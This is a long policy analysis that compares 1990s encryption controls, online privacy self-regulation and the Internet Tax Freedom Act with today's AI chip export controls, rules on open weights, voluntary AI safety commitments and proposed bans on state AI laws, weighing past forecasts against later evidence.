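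In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that existing policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002. The estimate included slower growth in industries that depended on encryption and savings businesses would miss by not using the internet. Spread over five years, it comes to $7 billion to $19 billion a year, much less than the 1996 study's annual figure, even though the institute counted more kinds of damage.

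Actual sales can't show whether either forecast was right, because nobody knows what sales would have been without controls. American exports of computers and parts rose from about $40 billion in 1995 to about $55 billion in 2000, and Microsoft's annual revenue rose from under $9 billion to $23 billion between its 1996 and 2000 financial years, but the industry could still have lost some business. Both forecasts also assumed that the controls would continue, but the government relaxed them in stages from 1996. Neither forecast can strictly be tested, although the $60 billion figure looks far too high.

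The companies had better evidence that foreign competitors existed. A 1997 survey found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, compared with 963 American ones. But a count of products is weak evidence of their quality. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals from an earlier version of the survey and found a British product that accepted a one-character key. The surveyors had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products on their list.

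### The cryptographers' warning

In May 1997 a group of leading cryptographers argued that key recovery would create "a new and vulnerable path" to people's data. They warned that anyone who stole or misused the stored keys could read everything those keys protected, and that a system serving thousands of police agencies and millions of users would be too complex to secure. Nobody built key recovery on that scale, so their forecast cannot be tested directly, but similar arrangements have since failed several times.

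Two flaws discovered in 2015, FREAK and Logjam, came from the export rules. Browsers and websites negotiate an encryption method when they connect. In 1997 Denning described this negotiation as an advantage, because American products could still communicate with their weaker export versions. Many websites kept supporting the weak methods long after the law stopped requiring them. An attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using a weak method, then break the encryption. For FREAK, researchers broke an export-grade key in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing. When the flaw became public, more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. With Logjam, an attacker who had spent a week preparing could break individual connections in about a minute.

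These flaws are strong evidence that a deliberate weakness can outlive the policy behind it, but weaker evidence about key escrow, where the encryption is strong and the danger comes from the stored keys.

Telephone networks are a closer comparison. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American carriers to build in a way for police to tap calls. In 2024 investigators discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The public evidence does not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, so the case mainly shows that such systems are attractive targets. In a clearer case, intruders switched on the built-in interception software at Vodafone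 Greece in 2004 and 2005 and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

There is also evidence that one party's back door can become another's. Jarvis and Martin describe the NSA's alleged sabotage of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Whoever chose certain values in the method could predict its output. Juniper, a network-equipment maker, used the method with its own values. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had changed its code, and researchers found that the change had replaced those values, letting the intruders read encrypted traffic. Together these cases strongly support the cryptographers' claim that built-in access creates risk, but they do not show how large the risk would be in a more carefully designed system.

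### The police reply and current demands in Europe

Police and intelligence officials answer that society already accepts some of this risk. Software companies keep secret keys for sending updates to hundreds of millions of devices, which could do enormous damage if stolen. Officials also point out that the market will not supply access by itself. Freeh conceded that companies would want spare keys for their stored files, but argued that they had no reason to keep keys to phone calls that had ended. Officials argue that a company's design choices should not block a search that a court has approved. This is a reasonable case for accepting some insecurity in return for solving serious crimes, but it does not refute the technical warning.

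Britain has pressed this case furthest. Its Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the ability to provide data. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the government had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups worldwide. Soon afterwards, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. American officials said in August 2025 that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order covering only British users' data. A national order like this resembles the arrangement Baker thought nobody had seriously tried in the 1990s. The technical problem remains, because Apple would still have to build a way in that someone else might find.

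In the European Union the dispute has been mainly about images of child sexual abuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to look for such material, including in encrypted messages. One method is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone compares each image with a list of known illegal ones before encrypting it. This leaves the encryption intact, but whoever controls the list decides what the phone reports. In November 2025 member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position. The Commission has continued to seek other forms of access, and in June 2025 it promised a technology roadmap on encryption.

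### From copyable code to chips

The United States now uses export controls to limit China's access to the computing power behind frontier AI. The National Research Council explained in 1996 that officials can control encryption hardware in roughly the same way as traditional munitions, but that software can be sent across a border over a telephone line and copied without limit. Smuggled AI chips can't be copied this way, and a company needs many thousands of them to train a leading model.

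Good alternatives are also harder to produce now. In the 1990s a foreign programmer could write strong encryption from published research, but advanced chips require factories and machinery that only a few companies can build. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated the buildings' power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside. The site has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

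A broader estimate points the same way as the comparison of two sites, which cannot by itself measure the gap between two countries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Both that paper and Cottier and Bye attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to export controls. Chinese chipmakers were already behind when the main controls began in 2022, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap. But they have clearly been harder to evade than the old limits on encryption software.

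Chip export controls have a weak point: a company can use a chip without possessing it. Chinese firms can rent computing power from data centres in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site.

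The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer between them. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

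The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sold there could end up in China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt.

Policy has loosened as well as tightened. Only ten months earlier, BIS had relaxed its treatment of direct sales to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS began to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, under strict conditions, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

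The new rule should be easier to enforce than the old limits on software, because a large data centre has an owner, a power supply and paying customers. But enforcement depends on providers finding out who really controls those customers, and a buyer can hide behind a shell company. Controls may also help foreign competitors. The presidential committee of 1998 found that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli encryption firms had benefited from the American limits. Chip controls similarly give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

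### Open weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a company publishes them, anyone can copy the file, so open weights resemble the encryption software of the 1990s much more than they resemble chips. The United States has hardly tried to control them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that created export controls only on closed weights, which their owners keep private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the export category for weights.

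Export controls had mixed results against encryption software, which was easy to copy. Anyone determined to get PGP could do so, but few people did, because it was hard to use. The export limit also kept strong encryption out of the default versions of popular products for several years. Controls on open weights might likewise reduce ordinary use while doing little to stop a skilled group. That would be a poor result if the main fear is that a few people will use a model to make a weapon. To prevent that, controls would have to apply before the weights are published, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

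A ban on publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. The appeals court in *Junger* protected source code because programmers read and learn from it. The claim that weights are speech seems weaker because nobody reads billions of numbers that way, although researchers do study and modify them. A licensing system with no deadlines and no appeal to a court would invite the objection Judge Patel made in *Bernstein*. Rules aimed at a model's dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend than rules aimed at the ideas in a research paper.

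### Location checks and remote shut-off

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slower reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

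Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, invoked Clipper in August 2025 when he argued against putting back doors and "kill switches" in chips. The comparison fits some proposals better than others. Clipper was dangerous because anyone with the stored keys could listen to calls. A simple location check does not need to reveal what a chip is computing. Someone who stole the secret key used in the check could make a smuggled chip appear to be in the right place, but the theft would not expose the customer's data.

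Remote shut-off would be much riskier. An attacker who gained control of it could disable everyone's computing, including that of hospitals and banks, and a company could not easily repair a fault in hardware it had already sold. Software that reported on customers' workloads would come closest to Clipper, because it would let outsiders see confidential work. Chipmakers might also put the same features in every chip to avoid producing two versions, as software companies did with 40-bit encryption. American customers would then bear the risks of features that the government had intended for exports.

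The commercial objection has also returned. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building them. In the 1990s foreign buyers had many sources of encryption, so they could easily refuse a product they distrusted. Today they have fewer sources of advanced chips and may accept a location check they dislike. American suppliers' advantage will shrink if Huawei and others improve, so a feature that collects only location and that buyers can inspect is more likely to last than one they must trust without inspecting.

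## Online privacy and the promise of self-regulation

Encryption protects a customer's details on their way to a website, but the site's owner can still read, keep and sell them. The Clinton administration left this problem to industry rather than regulating it, but said in its 1997 Framework that if private efforts could not provide effective protection, "we will reevaluate this policy".

Few policies of the 1990s included a test for when to abandon them. The self-regulation policy did not specify what would count as effective protection, who would decide, or when. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, filled the gap by measuring what websites disclosed to their visitors.

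### Notices, seals and P3P

The plan depended on notice and choice. A site would tell visitors what it collected and why, and visitors who disliked the terms could refuse them or go elsewhere. The White House expected disclosure to "stimulate market resolution of privacy concerns". The FTC, drawing on government reports that went back to 1973, also wanted people to be able to see and correct their records (access), companies to keep the data safe (security), and some penalty for companies that broke the rules.

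Privacy seals were industry's main method of enforcement. TRUSTe, founded by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and an industry consortium, launched its seal in June 1997. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), an FTC staff report, describes how the seal worked. A company signed a licence that set standards for handling data. TRUSTe planted traceable entries in the company's database to see whether it honoured customers' requests to be removed. TRUSTe could also call in outside auditors if it suspected a breach, and refer complaints to the FTC.

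TRUSTe's income came from the companies it was supposed to police. Using data from 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, judging by a security firm's ratings. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was meant to spare people from reading privacy policies. A site would publish its policy in a standard machine-readable format, and users would set their preferences once. The browser would compare the two. If they conflicted, it would warn the user or block the site's cookies, which are small files that a site stores on a visitor's computer to recognise it later. The World Wide Web Consortium finished the standard in 2002, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer used a short form of it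 to filter cookies.

But P3P had no way to check that a site's code was accurate. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined about 33,000 sites with short-form policies and found errors in roughly a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid code, which people recommended for getting cookies past the filter. Microsoft eventually dropped support for P3P.

### What the surveys found

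The FTC's first survey, in March 1998, covered more than 1,400 sites. In the resulting report, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues concluded that effective self-regulation had "not yet taken hold". Representative Billy Tauzin, a Louisiana Republican, told companies to write their own guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*. In 1999 the FTC relied on industry-funded surveys by Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor. It ran another survey of its own in early 2000 and published the results in *Privacy Online* (2000).

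| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 674 commercial sites of all sizes | 361 busy sites | 335 busy sites |
| Collected personal information | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Posted any privacy statement | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Posted a privacy policy | 2% (comprehensive policies only) | 44% | 62% |
| Addressed notice, choice, access and security | Not reported | 10% | 20% of sites that collected identifying data |
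| Busiest 100 or so: any privacy statement | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Busiest 100 or so: addressed all four | Not reported | 22% | 42% of sites that collected identifying data |

The jump from 14 to 88 per cent exaggerates the progress, because the first sample included small sites and the later ones did not. The rise from 71 to 100 per cent among the busiest sites is a fairer measure. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001), who became FTC chairman that year, also compared different groups of sites, contrasting the 2 per cent of all sites that had notices in 1998 with "virtually all" of the most popular sites in 2000. Among the most popular sites, 44 per cent already had a comprehensive policy in 1998.

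The scoring was also generous. In 2000 a site got credit for access if it let visitors update an email address, and for security if it mentioned security once. FTC staff found policies that contradicted themselves. One site said it did not sell or rent user information to anyone, then listed business partners and sponsors who might receive it.

In the main sample, 57 per cent of sites allowed cookies from other companies, as did 78 per cent of the busiest sites. These companies were mostly advertising networks that built profiles of people as they moved between sites. Only 22 per cent of the sites in the main sample that allowed such cookies told visitors, so customers could hardly punish the practice.

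### The vote to ask for a law

In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law. The law would have required consumer websites to give notice, choice, reasonable access and reasonable security, and would have let an agency write the details. The majority pointed out that only 8 per cent of sites in the main sample displayed a privacy seal.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected that it never weighed the costs of a law against the benefits. Swindle also caught an error in the comparison with 1999. The FTC had tightened its definitions between the two surveys, and under the most comparable definitions the share of sites covering all four principles had risen from 10 to 25 per cent, not to 20. Among the busiest sites it had risen from 22 to 57 per cent. Swindle thought the majority had set a standard that self-regulation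 could never meet, since no industry gets every member to follow its code.

Thomas Leary dissented in part. His statement, *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), supported a law that required clear notice and left the rest to customers. He wanted it to cover shops as well as websites, because a local bookshop could compile and sell the same reading list as an online one. Leary also explained how privacy differs from most purchases. Someone who buys a bad product loses at most its price, but personal information "may have spread and cannot be retrieved". That is a good reason to require notice, but it also weakens his case for relying on the market, because customers can punish a company only after the harm is done.

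### Why Congress passed no general law

Three days after the FTC published its report, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing. Most members seemed interested in at least a standard for notices, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. The administration had promised to reevaluate its policy, but it had only eight months left in office, and the promise did not bind its successor.

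Muris reversed the FTC's position in October 2001, calling for "more law enforcement, not more laws". He said that a recent financial-privacy law had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices", and that the cost of new rules mattered more because online growth was slowing. He promised to increase resources for privacy by 50 per cent and proposed a national do-not-call list for telemarketers. The list opened in 2003 and became very popular, but it was a binding rule rather than self-regulation.

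The FTC chief's critics identified a lasting problem with enforcing voluntary promises. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reports that privacy groups and some of his fellow commissioners said the approach would penalise only the companies that had adopted good practices. A company that had made no privacy promises could not be penalised for breaking them.

Later bills failed too. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one in 2002, and a House committee approved another in 2022 by 53 votes to 2, but neither reached a floor vote. By 2022, the main disagreements were over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

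### The exception for children under 13

Congress acted quickly on children's data. The 1998 survey included 212 children's sites, according to Tech Monitor. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues found that 89 per cent of them collected personal information from children, and only 23 per cent told children to ask a parent first. One site asked children whether they had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts. President Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) four months after the report.

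COPPA covers sites aimed at children under 13 and any other site that knows it is collecting a child's data. Before collecting the data, a site must notify a parent and get verifiable consent. Parents can inspect the data and stop its further use. The law also allows some self-regulation, since an industry group may write its own code if the FTC approves it.

Opponents correctly expected some services to stop serving children. Within weeks of the rules taking effect in April 2000, Swindle cited press reports that small companies had done so. One lawyer put her clients' compliance costs at $60,000 to $100,000 a year.

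Children lying about their age attracted less attention beforehand and became a bigger problem. A general service could avoid COPPA's duties by banning under-13s and accepting whatever birth date a user typed, so most large social networks did that. Children who lied about their age got adult accounts without COPPA's protections. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55 per cent of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and many of those parents had helped to create it. Common Sense Media found in 2021 that 38 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 had used social media.

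The law did have force where the FTC could show that a company knew children were using its service. Google paid $170 million in 2019 over data collected from children watching YouTube, and the game company Epic agreed to pay $275 million in 2022.

The FTC's 2025 amendments updated its children's privacy rule to better match current practice. Companies now need separate parental consent before sharing a child's data for targeted advertising or any other purpose the service does not require. They may not keep the data indefinitely, and the rule now covers biometric data such as voiceprints. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, notes that the rule also limits the use of children's data to train AI models. Companies had to comply with most of these requirements by April 2026. But the FTC still applies the rule to general services only when they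 actually know a user is a child, which gives them a reason not to find out their users' ages.

### Who foresaw tracking, and who expected fear to stop shopping

Engineers were among the first to foresee that cookies would be used to track people across websites. In February 1997 the internet's main standards body published a specification under which browsers would, by default, refuse new cookies from sites the user had not chosen to visit. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the leading browsers, left these cookies enabled. In 1999 DoubleClick, an advertising network, bought a company that held records of catalogue purchases. DoubleClick planned to link those records to people's browsing, but retreated in 2000 after privacy groups complained.

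The people who warned about profiling were right, and if anything they underestimated it. American internet advertising grew from $4.6 billion in 1999 to about $259 billion in 2024, much of it aimed at individuals. In 2014 the FTC reported that one data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, had 3,000 pieces of data on nearly every American consumer. Few people in 1999 imagined phones that would transmit their owners' locations all day.

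Swindle's hopes for technology mostly failed. He had cited AllAdvantage, which said it would help people profit from their own data, as evidence that the market was working, but the company closed in early 2001. P3P also failed to give individuals the "much greater control" that Muris expected.

The FTC's own forecast that mistrust would hold back online commerce looks poor. Its 2000 report cited one estimate of $2.8 billion in lost sales for 1999 and another of up to $18 billion by 2002, when total online sales were supposed to reach $40 billion. Swindle read the study behind the larger figure and found that it assumed industry would do nothing and the government would pass a law, which would confirm people's fears. The FTC was therefore arguing for a law with an estimate that counted such a law among the causes of the loss. Census Bureau figures put online retail sales in 2002 at about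 $45 billion, without a general law, so the forecast of a large loss failed. A smaller effect can't be tested, because nobody knows what wary customers would otherwise have spent.

Leary was right to warn that polls about privacy predict behaviour poorly, but that does not mean people were content. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that the average American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site they visited. People who skip the policies are saving time, and their clicks are weak evidence of what they would choose if the choice were easy.

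### Would strict rules have cost free services?

The best argument against the FTC's proposal was that it could be too expensive for free sites and new firms. Many sites gave away news, email and search, and paid for them with advertising. Swindle asked whether a site would charge everyone, cut its services or close if every visitor could refuse the use of their data and still use the site. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance, but it might stop a new firm from ever starting.

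COPPA provides some evidence for this. After settling a COPPA case in 2019, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos made for children. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that the affected channels then produced 13 per cent less material and some moved to other audiences.

Evidence from adults is more encouraging for regulation. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites, and most users refused. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Its revenue fell by about 1 per cent that year, then rose by 16 per cent the next, and Facebook and Instagram remained free. Smaller companies that relied on targeted advertising to find customers may have suffered more, which fits Swindle's concern about new firms.

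The 2000 proposal was also milder than many later laws. It would have let sites use data to complete a purchase without asking for consent, and it left open whether a site could offer discounts for information. Jason Catlett, a privacy campaigner, argued in ClickZ's *Privacy Advocates Pleased by New FTC Agenda* that industry's cost estimates assumed every company would build its own compliance software, when most would buy it. A notice-and-choice law would probably have forced few free services to close, but it might not have prevented much tracking, since many people would have clicked "agree".

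### Privacy law in late 2026

The United States still has no general privacy law, and Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* calls a federal standard "long-elusive". States have filled part of the gap, starting with California, whose law took effect in 2020. *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (IANS, 2026) reports that the Republican SECURE Data Act would replace 22 state laws with one national standard. Supporters say this would simplify compliance for small businesses, while critics say it would weaken stronger state protections.

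Legislation on children's data is again making faster progress. In June, House negotiators announced a bipartisan agreement on a children's internet safety bill with privacy and data-broker provisions (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). In September, a House subcommittee put off a social-media ban for children and advanced a parental-consent bill instead (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

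For adults in states without a privacy law, protection still depends largely on the FTC's general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under that power, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order.

### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

AI companies have made similar promises about safety. In July 2023 seven of them made eight commitments at the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies signed over the following year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. These documents list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe how the company will test for them and what safeguards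 it will add. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

Outside reviewers have found uneven compliance. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave no company an overall grade above C+ in its summer 2025 index. Like the FTC's surveys, these reviews mostly measure what companies say. A company would score badly if it had excellent security but kept it secret, and might score better than it deserved if it wrote well about poor security.

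Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement, which The Next Web described in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that one careful company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. But if a safety measure is practical for a company only when its competitors adopt it too, that is an argument for a rule that binds them all.

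House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the leading AI laboratories did not need the government to tell them to slow down. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that he opposed a moratorium on development because America would lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for Congress to act immediately. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently supported letting independent watchdogs assess how companies develop their models.

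The FTC is using its general powers again. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The inquiry could discourage false safety claims, but it could also lead companies to promise less, as Muris's critics feared in 2001.

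California's SB 53 tries to solve that problem by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so they can no longer choose to publish nothing. But each company still writes its own framework and can make it weak. Kraus thinks these provisions are a likely target of the White House's plan to override state rules on AI development.

### A test for ending self-regulation

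Neither Johnson's quoted remarks nor the White House's March 2026 legislative framework, as Kraus describes it, specifies what failure would justify binding safety rules. The 1997 policy was better on this point, because it at least acknowledged that self-regulation might fail. In the 2026 framework, the White House asks Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new rulemaking body for AI. It does tell Congress to watch the courts and consider acting if their copyright rulings leave gaps.

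The privacy record suggests how to set a stronger condition on self-regulation. The FTC had survey data and, from July 1998, a model law, but bad survey results had no automatic consequence. For AI, Congress could name an outside body to check whether each company follows its published framework, set a date for the first results, and pass in advance the rules that would apply if companies failed the check.

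The hardest choice is how much noncompliance to tolerate. Swindle was right that an industry code can be worthwhile even if some websites ignore it, because a careless website harms mainly its own customers. But a single frontier developer that ignored its safeguards could harm people who had never used its product. Self-regulation of frontier AI would therefore have to be tested by whether every leading developer complies, and by Swindle's own account no voluntary code can guarantee that.

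## The Internet Tax Freedom Act and bans on state AI laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the binding rules on developers come mainly from the states. Some politicians and companies want a federal law to temporarily stop states from regulating AI. The precedent they cite is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which President Clinton signed on 21 October 1998. It placed a moratorium, or temporary ban, on a few kinds of state and local tax. Its supporters predicted that such taxes would slow the spread of the internet.

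### What the Act barred

The law, as reproduced in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, bars state and local governments from taxing internet access, which mostly means the monthly bill from a provider. It also bars "multiple or discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. A tax is multiple if, for example, two states tax the same sale and neither gives credit for the tax paid to the other. It is discriminatory if it treats an online sale worse than a similar sale elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* gives the example that a state cannot tax a book sold on a shop's website at a higher rate than the same book sold in the shop.

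Other taxes stayed lawful, including ordinary sales tax on goods bought online. States that had taxed internet access before October 1998 could continue, and 13 initially qualified. To keep the protection, access providers had to offer new customers filtering software, and commercial websites with material harmful to minors had to take steps such as checking ages.

The original ban lasted three years. In the meantime, Congress set up a 19-member commission of federal, state and industry representatives to study internet taxation and report within 18 months. Any recommendation needed a two-thirds vote, which the members could not reach on the main tax questions.

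Congress then renewed the ban eight times. It let the ban lapse for 13 months from November 2003. In 2004 it extended the ban to DSL, a fast connection over telephone lines, because some states had been taxing DSL as a telephone service. In December 2015 it passed an extension of only 11 days. In February 2016, more than 17 years after the ban began as a three-year pause, Congress made it permanent and set the exemption for states with older taxes to end in June 2020. Only seven states were still using the exemption in 2016, and together they collected about $563 million a year.

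People often confuse the Act with the long dispute over sales tax on online purchases. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state could make a retailer collect sales tax only if the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Customers of other retailers were supposed to pay the tax themselves, and few did. The ruling, which concerned a mail-order company and came six years before the Act, therefore gave online shops a price advantage. The Court abandoned the physical-presence rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), and the Act stayed in force.

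### Did access taxes slow adoption?

The exemption created a natural experiment, because some states taxed internet access while the rest could not. If taxes slowed adoption, a smaller share of people in the taxing states should have gone online, other things being equal.

Bruce, Deskins and Fox (2004), in *Has Internet Access Taxation Affected Internet Use?*, tested whether state taxes on internet access affected the share of people who had it. They used data on every state for 1998, 2000 and 2001, and counted ten states with access taxes. They found no evidence of an effect in any of their statistical analyses.

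This is the most direct test of the 1998 forecast, but it could easily have missed a small effect. Most people then used dial-up, which typically cost about $20 a month, so a 5 per cent tax added only about a dollar. From late 1999, Texas, the largest taxing state, exempted the first $25 of the monthly bill, so many of its dial-up customers paid no tax.

Congress also asked for a study of broadband, which cost more than dial-up. In 2006 the GAO used a 2005 household survey to examine who bought it. Its model controlled for income, education and other household characteristics, and included a yes-or-no variable for whether the state taxed internet access. Households in states that taxed access seemed somewhat less likely to buy broadband, but the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the usual 5 per cent. The GAO had no data on prices, and warned that it could not tell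 whether the tax or something else about those states explained the difference. The difference by income was much clearer, with high-income households 39 percentage points more likely to have broadband than low-income ones.

Opponents of the Act later cited GAO's work as showing that taxes made no difference. In *Misinformation in the Internet Tax Freedom Act Debate* (2014), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, correctly objected that GAO had not found this and that nine taxing states were a small sample. But it wrongly claimed that GAO's result, which was significant at the 10 per cent level, would hold in at least 90 of 100 samples. Significance at that level means that if taxes had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong in up to 10 of 100 samples.

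The small number of taxing states also weakens ITIF's own case. Households in one state share terrain, providers and an economy, so thousands of survey answers from nine states are weaker evidence about state taxes than the number of households suggests. This makes both a null result and a barely significant positive result less convincing.

ITIF's better argument cited estimates by the economist Austan Goolsbee, which imply that a 1 per cent rise in the price of broadband cuts demand by about 2.75 per cent on average. At that rate, a 5 per cent tax would reduce subscriptions by nearly 14 per cent, and the gap between states that taxed broadband and states that did not should have been fairly easy to see. Goolsbee's figures came from the late 1990s, when broadband was a new luxury, and demand probably became less sensitive to price once people depended on it. The Center on Budget and Policy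 Priorities (2007), which opposed the ban, pointed out that most households without broadband had no computer or no interest in the internet, so a bill 5 or 10 per cent lower would not persuade them to subscribe.

The forecast that access taxes would noticeably slow adoption was therefore wrong, at least at the rates states charged, though the taxes may have had a small effect on broadband. ITIF's *The Case for Tax-Free Internet Access* (2007) credited the Act with contributing to nine years of economic growth. The evidence does not support this much larger claim. Denmark charged 25 per cent value-added tax on internet access and in 2014 still had more fixed broadband subscriptions per person than the United States.

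### From a 2.5 per cent price rise to $48 billion

The claim returned in June 2025, when the Senate was considering a ban on state AI laws. CCIA, a trade association that had opposed key recovery in the 1990s, estimated in *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025) what the economy would have lost in 2014 without the Act. It began with a study from the Phoenix Center, a think tank that had warned in *New Study Shows Failure to Renew Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2014) that ending the Act's ban would set broadband adoption back many years.

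| Step | CCIA's figure | What the figure implies |
|---|---|---|
| State taxes raise the price of broadband | 2.5% | About $1 a month on a $40 bill |
| Customers give up connections | About 5 million: 1.2% of fixed and 1.7% of mobile | Demand falls by 0.5–0.7% for each 1% added to the price |
| The economy produces less | About $48 billion in 2014 | About $9,600 for each lost connection |
| The federal government collects less tax | Over $8 billion | About 17% of the lost output |

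The estimate of lost connections is fairly conservative, since it assumes that customers are much less sensitive to price than Goolsbee found. The step from connections to output is weaker. CCIA based it on international studies of how economies grew as broadband spread, which measure the average effect of connecting a population. But people who would cancel over an extra $12 a year must value the connection at only slightly more than they already pay, so it is hard to believe that the economy would lose $9,600 each time one of them cancelled.

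Other people benefit when someone goes online, so the loss to the economy could exceed what the customer gives up. But if each lost connection cost the economy $1,000 a year, about twice the price of the subscription, the total would be $5 billion.

The calculation also depends on what the states would have done without the Act. CCIA calls an average tax of 2.5 per cent conservative, arguing that many states would have charged more. But almost half of the original taxing states had dropped their taxes by 2016, although the law let them continue. A letter in The Washington Times (2014) complained that others had misused its author's estimate of $7 billion a year in potential tax revenue, since states would first have to decide to tax access and few officials wanted to. Halving the average tax would roughly halve the estimated loss.

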